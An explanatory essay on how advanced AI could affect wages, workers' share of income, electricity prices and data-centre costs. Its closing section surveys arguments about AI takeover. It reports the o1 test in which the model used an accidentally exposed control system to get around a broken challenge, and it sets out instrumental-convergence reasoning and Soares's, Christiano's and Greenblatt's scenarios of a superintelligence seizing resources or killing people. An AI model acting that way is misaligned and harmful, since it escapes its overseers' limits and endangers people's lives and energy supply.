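- H is the sum of the compute-equivalents of people whose most valuable work machines also do.
- N is the output from people doing supplementary work that machines leave to them.

Restrepo's formula adds Q and H, which makes a big difference to wages. Extra compute raises output without making people any more productive. In most economic models, by contrast, more or better machines make each worker more productive. If output were the square root of the product of compute and labour, four times as much compute would double wages.

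A worker who does the same job as AI earns the value of the compute she saves. This equals A, the value of a unit of compute, times her compute-equivalent, the number of units needed to do her work. People who do supplementary work earn less than this, because otherwise it would be profitable to replace them. In Smith's example, a unit of compute earns $2,000 and an hour of a doctor's work would take a fifth of a unit, so replacing her would cost $400 an hour. She earns $200 an hour, so employing her is cheaper.

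### What workers would earn

Smith and Restrepo disagree about how more compute would affect these wages. Smith expects the value of AI's time to rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, when chips are the main constraint, companies use the first chips for the most valuable jobs. Each later chip adds less, until the value of compute settles at A. Total wages rise, then level off. If software is the main constraint instead, wages can drop suddenly when a new program takes over a job, and a group of workers always takes a pay cut when its last remaining job is automated.

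Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research. Better technology makes both compute and labour more productive, so wages keep rising. How fast they rise depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In one plausible case, compute grows by 10 per cent a year, technology and wages by 5 per cent, and output by 15 per cent. Wages double every 14 years, as Smith hopes, but workers' share of total income falls every year.

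An index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to replace a worker, she competes with half an H100, which costs $1.37 an hour. No rich country has a minimum wage that low. If replacing her takes 10^17 FLOP/s, the compute costs $137 an hour, and most people could earn more than they do now.

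The low figure wouldn't apply immediately after the right software appeared, because today's chip rents reflect what today's AI can do. If half an H100 could do a job that pays $50 an hour, companies would offer up to $100 an hour for the whole chip. At 10^15 FLOP/s per worker, all the AI chips sold through 2025 could replace only about 40 million people, so rents would stay high and most wages wouldn't fall at first. Wages would fall as factories made more chips, as Newman argues.

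### The limit on workers' share of income

Restrepo uses his model to put an upper limit on the share of total income that goes to workers:

**Workers' share of income ≤ H / (H + Q)**

In this formula, H covers everyone, including people who do supplementary work. Each worker earns no more than A times her compute-equivalent, so all workers together earn at most A × H. The owners of compute earn A × Q. Dividing A × H by the total cancels A and leaves the human share of compute.

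Workers' share of income can fall to almost nothing while their wages stay the same. Suppose all workers together are equivalent to 100 units of compute, and each unit, whether human or machine, earns $1. Workers then earn $100 in total, however many units the machines have. That is half of all income if the machines also have 100 units, 1 per cent if they have 9,900, and 0.01 per cent if they have 999,900.

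Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 FLOP/s, citing a 2023 estimate by AI Impacts. The AI chips sold through 2025 have 40 times that capacity. If eight billion people each have 10^15 FLOP/s, using the higher figure lowers the limit on workers' share of income only from 99.99 to 99.5 per cent, so it has no practical effect yet. Workers already receive much less than that, because part of the income goes to the owners of land, buildings and ordinary machines, which the model leaves out.

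Restrepo's figure for the distant future reduces the workers' share much further, to less than a trillionth of a trillionth. He cites estimates that compute could eventually reach 10^54 FLOP/s. Chips near the Landauer limit that erased ten bits per operation would need the entire output of about 80 million Suns to reach that speed. An economy confined to the solar system would fall far short of it unless it used a very different kind of computer.

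He also uses estimates of the brain's computing power as workers' compute-equivalents, but a payroll program does the work of many clerks with a tiny fraction of one brain's operations. If most jobs are like this, H is much smaller and the limit is lower.

### What a cap on compute would change

Restrepo assumes that compute grows without bound. If that growth stops, the limit on workers' share levels off above zero. The next table shows this level for eight billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each, under several caps on the power used by AI. The third column assumes that chips reach the estimated limit of silicon technology, 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The last column also assumes software that needs a tenth as much compute to replace a worker.

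| Cap on AI's power | Current chips | Best silicon chips | Best silicon chips and better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW (all AI chips sold through 2025) | 99.5% | 50% | 9% |
| 108 GW (projected use by all data centres in 2030) | 98% | 22% | 3% |
| 1 TW | 86% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 500 TW (1 watt per square metre of waste heat) | 1% | 0.006% | 0.0006% |

These are upper limits, so workers could receive less. The formula also applies only once machines can do all bottleneck work. In the top left cell, AI has as much computing power as one person for every 200 alive and couldn't run an economy alone, so employers would still need people. Wages would depend on the supply of human skills, as they do today.

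The table also shows that Smith's remedy, a cap on energy, would protect wages well at first but less and less as chips improved. To protect wages for longer, a government would have to lower the cap each year or limit compute directly, and even a limit on compute wouldn't stop software from improving. An energy cap is more reliable for its other purpose, leaving enough energy for people. At 108 gigawatts, data centres would use about 3 per cent of the electricity the world now generates, however good their chips became.

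### Korinek's model of a fixed energy supply

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and live as people did before. He admits that this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land and energy, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects AI to help increase the supply of both. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise even if the supply stayed fixed, and that people own those resources too. This is less reassuring for people who have only a wage than for those who own land or energy resources.

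Anton Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, builds his model around a scarce resource. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until there is barely enough food to go round. In the model, people and machines both supply labour, use up resources to maintain themselves, and become more numerous when they get more than they need.

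A simple version of his model shows how this works. Output is:

**Y = √(T × (P + 10 × M))**

T is the energy supply, fixed at 100, P is the number of people, and M is the number of machines. Each machine does the work of ten people. Each person and each machine needs one unit of output a year to survive or keep running. The table compares three cases, with the human population held at 100 as long as people survive.

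| | Machines | Output | Wage per person | Total income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| People own the energy and the machines | 240 | 500 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Machines own the energy | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without machines, each person earns half a unit of income from work and half from an equal share of the energy. If people can build machines, they add them until one more would produce only enough for its own upkeep. Wages fall by four-fifths, because people now share the energy with machines that do far more work than they do. But the energy becomes much more valuable, so a person with an equal share of it is 2.6 times as rich as before. Someone who owns no energy has only the reduced wage, which is too low to live on.

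In the third case, machines keep all the output and use it to build more machines, until there are 1,000 and they need everything they produce. A person working in this economy would earn a twentieth of what she needed to live, or a two-hundredth if each machine did the work of 100 people instead of ten. The economy would run without people, since machines would both do the work and use the output.

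Korinek shows that human wages and numbers head towards zero as machines improve, unless one of three conditions holds:

- People keep ownership of everything, including the machines.
- The machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that people's goods require.
- The machines need something that only human labour can provide.

A superintelligence that could do any job would rule out the third condition, and the second is implausible because machines and people both need energy. Ownership is therefore the most important condition. Korinek notes that machines could gain wealth legally, by being more productive or more patient than people, or illegally, through manipulation or force. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he suggests that governments could guarantee everyone a subsistence income, reserve some property for people alone, or steer the development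 of technology. Smith's energy cap and national resource fund are versions of the first two proposals.

This can begin without machines having legal rights. Korinek sees large technology companies as an early form of the same thing, because they spend huge sums improving their own systems and their shareholders have little control over them. Technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, according to *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business article about his work. Spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026 is approaching 50 times that. But people still own these companies and decide what they build, so for now the world is much closer to the second case in the table than to the third.

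### What AI companies could pay for electricity

The rental price of an H100 gives a rough idea of how much more AI companies could pay for electricity than households do. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatt-hours an hour, so at a rent of $2.74 an hour, its owner takes in $1.83 for every kilowatt-hour it uses, while American households pay roughly 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The owner also has to pay for the hardware. If the chip costs $30,000 and its share of the servers, network and building costs another $20,000, the total comes to $1.14 an hour over five years of constant use. This leaves $1.60 an hour to pay for 1.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so the break-even price is $1.07 per kilowatt-hour. If customers rent the chip only 70 per cent of the time, the break-even price falls to about 74 cents. Interest and staff costs would lower it further.

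Someone deciding whether to buy a chip has to count the cost of the hardware, but someone who already owns one will keep it running as long as the rent it earns covers the electricity. The table shows the most each could pay for electricity at different rents.

| H100 rent per hour | For a new chip, per kWh | For an installed chip, per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| $6.62 (second half of 2023) | $3.65 | $4.41 |
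| $3.53 (median advertised price, October 2026) | $1.59 | $2.35 |
| $2.74 (actual rentals, October 2026) | $1.07 | $1.83 |
| $1.41 | $0.18 | $0.94 |

The 2023 rent comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Rents had fallen to about $2.80 by the middle of 2025 as chips became more plentiful. They were still at that level in early 2026, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found a 35 per cent rise in H100 rents since January. Buyers of new chips could still outbid households unless rents fell by almost half from $2.80, to $1.41.

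At $1.07 per kilowatt-hour, an average American household's electricity would cost more than $11,000 a year instead of $1,900. A well-off family would pay that rather than live without light or a refrigerator, but a poor one couldn't afford it. Many factories would close long before prices got that high. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes about 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $15, but the metal sells for around $3.

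AI companies won't push electricity prices that high while they have few chips. They can pay ten times what households do, but all the AI chips sold through 2025 would use less than 1 per cent of the world's electricity, so the chips' owners only have to outbid the users who value electricity least. Local shortages can still raise prices a great deal, but across a whole country the scarcity of chips protects people's access to energy as well as their jobs.

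This protection would weaken if AI became good enough to replace workers. If half an H100 could do a job that pays $20 an hour, the whole chip would earn $40 an hour, and its owner could pay about $26 per kilowatt-hour. The high price of compute that protects wages in Smith's argument would therefore give AI's owners far more money to spend on energy. It would also give them a strong reason to build more chips, and with enough chips they could use far more of the energy they could afford.

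In the extreme case, chips become so cheap that energy is the only scarce input. A worker then earns only what it costs to power the machine that could replace her. If that machine runs at 10^15 FLOP/s on current hardware, her hourly wage buys 0.75 kilowatt-hours, whatever the price of electricity. The table converts the wages from a 2,000-hour work year into a constant supply of power.

| Compute needed to replace a worker | Power her wages buy, current chips | Power her wages buy, best silicon chips |
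|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 1.7 W | 0.009 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 170 W | 0.9 W |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 17,000 W | 86 W |

If an AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s to do a worker's job, she couldn't afford the 1,500 watts it takes to feed an American, even with today's chips. If it needs 10^17 FLOP/s, she could live very comfortably at first, but once chips reached the limits of silicon, her wages would buy less than the 100 watts her own body uses.

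## Effects of data centres on electricity supply and prices so far

Data centres and households already share power grids, so economists can look for early signs of competition between them. Up to 2024, electricity prices in US states tended to rise less where demand grew faster. The country's largest grid has since become an exception, with customers paying billions of dollars more because of data centres, including some that may never open.

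### How new demand changes a bill

An electricity bill mainly covers the costs of generating and delivering power. In a wholesale market, the grid operator runs the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them. A new data centre may force the operator to run a more expensive plant, which raises the price of all the power sold in that hour. If prices stay high, investors have a reason to build more plants, and these bring prices down again.

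Delivery works differently because most of its cost is fixed. Suppose a utility spends $600 million a year on its grid and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 6 cents to deliver each one. A data centre then buys another billion kilowatt-hours a year. If it needs no new lines, the charge falls to 5.5 cents for everyone. If the utility has to spend an extra $60 million a year to serve it, the charge stays at 6 cents, and if it has to spend an extra $150 million, the charge rises to 6.8 cents. New customers therefore raise the delivery charge only if serving them costs more per kilowatt-hour than serving the existing ones.

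### The Berkeley study of 48 states

*Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) examined which effect had been stronger. The researchers, most of them at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, calculated how much the average price in each of the 48 contiguous states changed between 2019 and 2024, after inflation. They then used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to estimate how much of the change was associated with growth in demand. Their model also accounted for rooftop solar panels, wind and solar farms, state renewable energy targets, gas prices, power cuts, earlier price trends and the special case of California, where wildfires have been very expensive for utilities.

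A 10 per cent increase in a state's demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The researchers repeated the analysis for four earlier, overlapping five-year periods. The relationship was in the same direction in all five periods but statistically significant in only three.

Wiser and his co-authors think this happened because utilities spent much of their money on repairing and replacing old equipment, which they would have had to do anyway, and higher sales spread that cost more widely. The results for rooftop solar fit this explanation, since people with solar panels buy less from the grid and leave others to cover more of the fixed costs. An increase in rooftop solar equal to 5 per cent of a state's electricity sales was associated with a price 1.1 cents higher.

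Ostrovsky adds that electricity prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an especially large share of electricity, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. The average American price rose 23 per cent between 2019 and 2024, roughly in line with inflation. Adjusted for inflation, prices fell in 31 states and rose in 17.

A saving of 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour would come to about $64 a year for a typical American household, but households may not have received it. When Wiser and colleagues looked at household prices alone, the relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Businesses accounted for most of the growth in demand, and utilities have tended to divide their costs in ways that favour large customers.

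The study also has limits as evidence about data centres. It measures all growth in demand, so a new car factory counts the same as a data centre. Cause and effect could also run the other way, with cheap electricity attracting new demand. The researchers argue that this effect is small over five years, because customers don't change their use much when prices change. This argument is convincing for households but less so for data-centre companies, which can choose which state to build in.

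Utilities often recover the cost of new lines over decades, so bills in 2024 may not include the full cost of what they had built by then. The data also end just before the recent price surge in the mid-Atlantic region, which the researchers cite as an example of the effect of rising demand.

### The 76 per cent rise in PJM

That surge happened on the grid run by PJM Interconnection, which covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, Pennsylvania and Ohio, as well as Washington, DC. An independent company, Monitoring Analytics, checks PJM's markets for unfair pricing. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale power on the grid cost 76 per cent more than a year earlier. Headlines attributed the rise to data centres, including Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) and Marshall's *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026).

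Ostrovsky attributes up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. The breakdown for April in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) supports the lower figure. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $54.67 | $97.56 | 73% |
| Capacity | $3.57 | $17.78 | 24% |
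| Transmission | $17.86 | $18.80 | 2% |
| Other services and administration | $1.68 | $2.39 | 1% |
| Total | $77.78 | $136.53 | 100% |

Nearly three-quarters of the rise came from the price of energy itself. According to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Surge as Capacity Prices Spike on Data Center Demand*, Monitoring Analytics blamed this mainly on fuel costs, congested power lines and companies using their market power when the grid was under stress. A winter storm in the last week of January probably explains much of it, since the total cost of power averaged $191 per megawatt-hour that month and $85 in March. Demand over the whole quarter was just 3.1 per cent higher than a year earlier.

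Data centres had a much clearer effect on capacity costs. PJM pays power plants to promise to be available when demand peaks. It forecasts the peak for a future year, buys enough of these promises at an auction and charges the cost to customers. Plants in the same area get the same price, so when supply is tight, a small increase in expected demand can raise the price paid to every plant. Capacity costs rose from about $4 to $18 per megawatt-hour in June 2025, when the results of a new auction took effect.

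Monitoring Analytics estimated the effect of data centres by calculating what the auctions would have cost without them. According to RTO Insider, Monitoring Analytics attributed 63 per cent of that auction's cost to data centres, or $9.3 billion of $14.7 billion. Applying that share to the first quarter of 2026 gives about $11 per megawatt-hour, nearly a fifth of the total rise. Ostrovsky's "up to a quarter" is close to the entire increase in capacity costs, so it is better read as an upper limit on this part of the effect.

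These estimates leave out any increase in the price of energy that data centres may have caused by using up spare supply. According to Utility Dive (2026), data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour between January and July through their effect on capacity costs alone, or 9 per cent of the wholesale price. If utilities passed this cost on evenly, a household with average American consumption would pay about $9 more a month.

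The payments will continue for years because PJM holds its auctions in advance. In July, Monitoring Analytics calculated that data centres had added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four auctions, which cover June 2025 to May 2029. That is 46 per cent of the total customers must pay for capacity in those years.

### Forecasts or real demand

These figures include data centres that PJM expects as well as those already running. A piece in RTO Insider argued that counting the expected ones may have cost consumers billions of dollars for nothing. A single data centre can need well over 100 megawatts, and plans to build one have little to do with the local economy. Utilities may never supply most of the projects that have requested a connection. A developer can also ask several utilities for power but build in only one place, so one project could appear in more than one forecast.

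PJM's auction forecasts put data centres' demand at 7.9 gigawatts for the year beginning in June 2025 and 21.5 gigawatts three years later, an increase of 4 to 5 gigawatts a year. Actual average demand from all customers rose by only about 2.1 gigawatts between the first seven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. This doesn't prove the forecasts wrong, because the weather also affects demand and many of the data centres aren't due to open until later. Data centres also seem to have caused some of the growth, since demand grew faster at off-peak times than at peak times, as it would if the new customers ran day and night.

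Monitoring Analytics agrees that forecasts drove the auction results, but it also thinks PJM doesn't have enough capacity to serve the data centres that want to connect, according to Utility Dive. If it is right, customers are paying early for a coming shortage. If most of the projects never open, customers will have paid existing power plants higher prices and received very little in return. They are unlikely to get the money back either way, since Monitoring Analytics describes the effect on prices as irreversible.

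Critics of the forecasts point to Texas, which has also attracted many data centres. Its power plants earn money mainly by selling energy, and it has no capacity auction like PJM's, so forecasts of future demand have much less effect on what customers pay today. Ostrovsky reports that prices in Texas rose in line with the national average, far less than in PJM.

The comparison makes it more likely that PJM's rules magnified the effect of data centres, but Texas can also add wind farms, solar farms and batteries quickly, and its weather is different. Forecasts can't explain most of last winter's increase in PJM, because they mainly affect capacity costs, which made up only a quarter of the increase.

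### Making data centres pay

Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centres out of the main capacity auction and hold a separate one for them. Data centre owners would then pay for the capacity they need, and any shortage would raise the price only for them. Monitoring Analytics has also suggested that data centres should either bring their own new power supplies, in return for a faster connection, or accept cuts when power is short.

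In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a rule to deter speculative data centre projects in the area served by AEP Ohio, a large utility in PJM. New data centres there must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they say they need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Once developers had to commit money, requests to the utility fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. This is good evidence that many of the earlier requests weren't serious, at least in this part of PJM.

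In the same year, Texas passed a law that makes very large new electricity users pay for studies of their grid connection and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in the state. In August 2026 the state paused grid approvals for new data centres. A pause gives planners time to work out which projects are real, but it can also delay companies that are willing to pay their full costs.

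Ireland began to ration connections earlier, mainly because the grid around Dublin, where many of its data centres are, had become too crowded to take more. In 2021 the Irish regulator told grid companies to give preference to projects in less crowded areas and to those that could generate their own power or reduce their use on request. New connections around Dublin almost stopped, though data centres could still have connected elsewhere in the country. A policy announced in December 2025 allows large new data centres again, provided they have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match their demand.

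Requiring data centres to supply their own electricity can harm their neighbours in other ways. The gas turbines that xAI used in Memphis reportedly had no pollution controls. According to Ostrovsky, University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived.

A cheaper option is for data centres to use less power when everyone else needs it most. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts of demand if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25 per cent, with all of the cuts at peak times. But a training run may need steady power for weeks, and operators earn nothing from idle chips.

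### Sharing costs and bidding for power

PJM, the grid operator, buys capacity on behalf of its customers and divides the cost among them, so households pay more without anyone having outbid them. In economists' models of competition for energy, by contrast, AI's owners outbid poorer buyers until some of them can't afford energy. An extra $9 a month is a burden for a poor family, but regulators could remove much of it by dividing the cost differently. The companies that use the electricity sell AI and other services to people, but the people who pay the higher bills may not be the ones who benefit.

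Data-centre owners could easily afford to pay all the capacity charges attributed to them. Monitoring Analytics puts these at $6.3 billion for the year from June 2028. If all 21.5 gigawatts of data centres in the forecast open and run constantly, that comes to 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5 cents an hour for an H100 that uses 1.5 kilowatts. This is less than 2 per cent of the chip's current rent. Charging data centres the full amount would therefore protect other customers without stopping many useful projects.

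For the same reason, higher charges would do little to reduce data centres' demand in a real shortage. The authorities would then have to decide whose power to cut. In Texas, a 2025 law lets the grid operator order very large new users to cut back or switch to their own generators in an emergency.

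## Whether a superintelligence would leave people the energy they need

A rule that makes data centres cut back in a shortage protects households only while someone can enforce it. If a superintelligence overpowered everyone able to enforce it, people would have only the energy it chose to leave them. Nobody has observed such a system, so claims about what it would choose rest almost entirely on argument. Once it could collect energy in space, leaving people enough would mean giving up almost none of its supply, so much of the disagreement is about whether it would care about them even slightly.

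### Why almost any goal gives an AI a reason to want energy

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI with a harmless goal isn't necessarily harmless. He expected any sufficiently advanced AI to have certain tendencies, or "drives", unless its designers explicitly counteract them. These include improving itself, protecting itself and acquiring resources. One of his examples is a robot built only to play chess. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

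The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that AIs with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Energy and matter are useful for nearly everything, including running computers and building and defending factories, so he expected most superintelligences to seek more of both.

An AI whose goal has no upper bound, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, always gains from another watt. Bostrom pointed out that an AI with a limited goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could also use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had really made 32. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the AI would have no reason to stop if using extra resources had no downside and it had no better use for them. This assumes that the AI wants the highest possible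 chance of success. An AI that settled for 99.9 per cent, or whose goal included a limit on effort, could stop much sooner.

The philosopher Gallow tested the thesis in *Instrumental Convergence?* using decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He considered an AI with desires picked at random and concluded that it was no more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. One reader objected that his models contained no action like gathering resources now to have better options later, which is what the thesis is about. Random desires are also a poor guide to the AIs that companies want, because developers train their systems to finish long and difficult tasks, most of which take resources.

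### The sunlight argument

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would have a use for the Earth, contrary to what some people think, even though the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that captures all its light. The Earth receives about 4.5×10^-10 of the Sun's output, so the AI would give up that fraction of its energy if it left a hole for sunlight to reach the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily send.

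Even if Arnault gave away his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion gifts, and he could spend it on far more than two billion things. Yudkowsky argues that an AI's wealth is very weak evidence about whether people would get any of it, though they would get a share if the AI wanted them to have one.

He also rejects the hope that people could buy their sunlight through trade. Comparative advantage doesn't show that the stronger of two producers would gain more from trade than from taking the other's land. For trade to protect people, their work would have to be worth more to the AI than what it could make with the same sunlight. That looks unlikely, because in an economy limited only by energy, a person's wages could buy less power than her body uses.

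The argument also depends on at least one AI trying to take all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects companies to build one because a less ambitious AI would be less profitable. He writes that if OpenAI's AI went off to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He adds that limits on an AI's ambition might not last. An AI that settles for "good enough" results could still build a more ambitious AI to do its work, because the results would still be good enough. And if an AI had a hundred goals, one without an upper bound could be enough to make it try to take all the sunlight.

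His practical example is a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems can produce an AI that gets around obstacles in ways nobody planned. It's much weaker evidence for unlimited ambition, because the model had a task with a clear end and nothing in the account shows it taking more than the task required.

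An AI might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that building computers takes mass and energy, and that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. If the AI took the Sun apart, a hole in a Dyson shell would not help, but the AI could still supply the Earth with artificial light. Providing as much light as the planet receives now for five billion years would take 2.7×10^34 joules, roughly one part in 50 billion of the energy the Sun's mass could release through nuclear fusion.

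### How much energy people need

Yudkowsky himself notes that keeping everyone alive would take little energy. Eight billion people need 800 gigawatts of food energy, which is 4% of humanity's present energy use. The table compares both figures with the energy supply an AI might control at different stages.

| Energy supply | Food energy for everyone (0.8 TW) | Present human energy use (20 TW) |
|---|---|---|
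| Present world supply, 20 TW | 1 part in 25 | All of it |
| 500 TW | 1 part in 600 | 1 part in 25 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth, 170,000 TW | 1 part in 200,000 | 1 part in 9,000 |
| The Sun's whole output, 3.8×10^14 TW | 1 part in 500 trillion | 1 part in 19 trillion |

The food column gives a bare minimum, because crops turn very little sunlight into food. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, which receives about 2,900 terawatts of sunlight. That is 3,600 times the energy people get from eating, and nearly 2 per cent of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that left people their farms would therefore give up far more than the 800 gigawatts people get from food, but still only about one part in 130 billion of the Sun's total output.

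### Whether slight concern would be enough

Paul Christiano agrees that an AI takeover could kill billions of people, but in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?* he puts the chance at about 50 per cent rather than 99. He estimates that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a very weak preference for or against people's survival would matter more than the energy gained. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and he says most societies would spend far more on protecting the environment or on respecting gods they don't believe in.

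This also weakens Yudkowsky's comparison with random gifts. People would have built the AI and interacted with it, so to the AI they wouldn't be just one of countless possible causes. Christiano thinks the messy process that forms an AI's preferences could easily leave it with some concern for them. Another commenter suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI would leave existing people alone even if it didn't especially like people or want to create any.

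Christiano also thinks an AI could have a selfish reason to spare people. If humans somewhere kept control of their own AIs, they could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has conquered its makers, and reward the AI if it treats them kindly. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might decide that sparing people was a precaution worth a trillionth of its resources.

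Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, finds arguments of this kind plausible but calls it "totally insane" to depend on an AI's kindness. He first estimated a 50 per cent chance that an AI whose goals conflicted with people's would kill more than 99 per cent of them after taking over, and a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. He later lowered the first estimate to about 20 per cent, and gave a 40 per cent chance that it would kill more than half.

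Soares replied that his essay was about an AI with no concern for people at all, and that he hadn't thought much about other cases. He thinks it's moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but doubts that this would save the people alive today. People who preserve nature often want to change it to suit their own values, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. Similarly, an AI could replace humanity with a version it liked better. He thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as making it share human values in general.

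He gives another reason for killing people that has nothing to do with energy. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks getting rid of people would be easier than watching them all. One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. With the best possible silicon chips, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s would draw less than 4 watts, so the commenter's claim is plausible for an AI with mature technology, but not for one still using today's chips.

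Christiano has the stronger argument about how much an AI would give up by leaving people the energy they need. Neither side can show what an AI would care about, but an AI seems likely enough to care a little about people that near-certainty of extinction is hard to justify. Humanity still couldn't count on that concern to survive, because an AI could care about people in a way they would hate.

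### The early period on Earth

All these tiny fractions are for an AI that already has the Sun's energy or more. At first it would have only what it could get on Earth, and leaving people the energy they need would take a much larger fraction of that. If it controlled the present world supply, leaving people their current energy use would take all of it.

Plants, animals and microbes contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2×10^22 joules, equal to 32 years of humanity's present energy use. An AI short of power might therefore have a reason to burn them. It would have much less reason once it could collect much more of the Sun's energy, because the Earth receives 2×10^22 joules of sunlight in about 32 hours and the Sun gives off that much in about 50 millionths of a second.

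Limiting waste heat could require an AI to give up even more energy than feeding people would. Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth that wrecks the climate is a much more plausible cause of mass death than a Dyson shell. An AI that used nuclear power would have to stop at 500 terawatts to keep its waste heat to 1 watt per square metre. If it instead released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, about 120,000 terawatts, the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to nearly 70°C, even if the atmosphere trapped heat no better than it does now. People would die even if the AI took none of their food or electricity. To keep the planet habitable, the AI would have to give up more than 99 per cent of that power.

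This limit would apply only until the AI could move its power plants and computers into space. If its energy use started at 20 terawatts, it would reach 500 terawatts in less than five years by doubling every year, or in less than five months by doubling every month. The drawback of sparing people is therefore the time the AI would lose by growing more slowly on Earth before moving into space. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. For an AI that expected to use the resources of other galaxies for ten billion years, a month would be about one part in 120 billion.

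Losing a month could matter a great deal if several AIs were competing. It would leave an AI about 6 per cent smaller than an otherwise equal rival if their industries doubled every year, and half the rival's size if they doubled every month. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A relatively weak AI might also kill many people while still fighting them for control, even if it would willingly have spared them later, when it had plenty of energy.

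Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he's right, that AI would have less reason to hurry, since no rival could overtake it. His prediction that it would kill everyone would then depend more on its indifference to people, or on its fear that they would build a competitor.

### Institutions that no longer need people

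People could also lose the energy they need without any AI seizing power or wanting to harm them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't run without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders.

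If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that didn't. Workers would have less money to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what they need. Governments could live on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to voters. Automated forces might follow an order to fire on a crowd that soldiers or police could have refused. Kulveit and colleagues think each of these changes would speed up the others. For example, a company that no longer needed workers could spend its profits on lobbying against laws that protected them.

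People might not notice the danger at first, because the economy could grow quickly and many of them could become richer. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets would stop maintaining supplies that only people used. Some things could stay very cheap even then, so a person might have endless entertainment but be unable to heat her home. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this scenario into a flowchart in which no step requires an AI to intend harm, yet people end up unable to afford what they need to survive.

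This is a serious problem for the remedies economists have proposed. Noah Smith's cap on data centres' energy use would work only if governments kept enforcing it, and a guaranteed income would make people dependent on whoever paid it. Kulveit and his co-authors warn that when a government supports its citizens instead of living on their taxes, it gains economic power over them. They compare this to the situation in states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their people.

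Oil states show that a government can stop depending on its people's taxes without cutting off their energy. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia have long sold electricity and petrol to their citizens at very low prices, although those citizens have little say in government. But rulers there still need loyal soldiers and want to avoid unrest, and an automated state might not have those reasons to keep people content.

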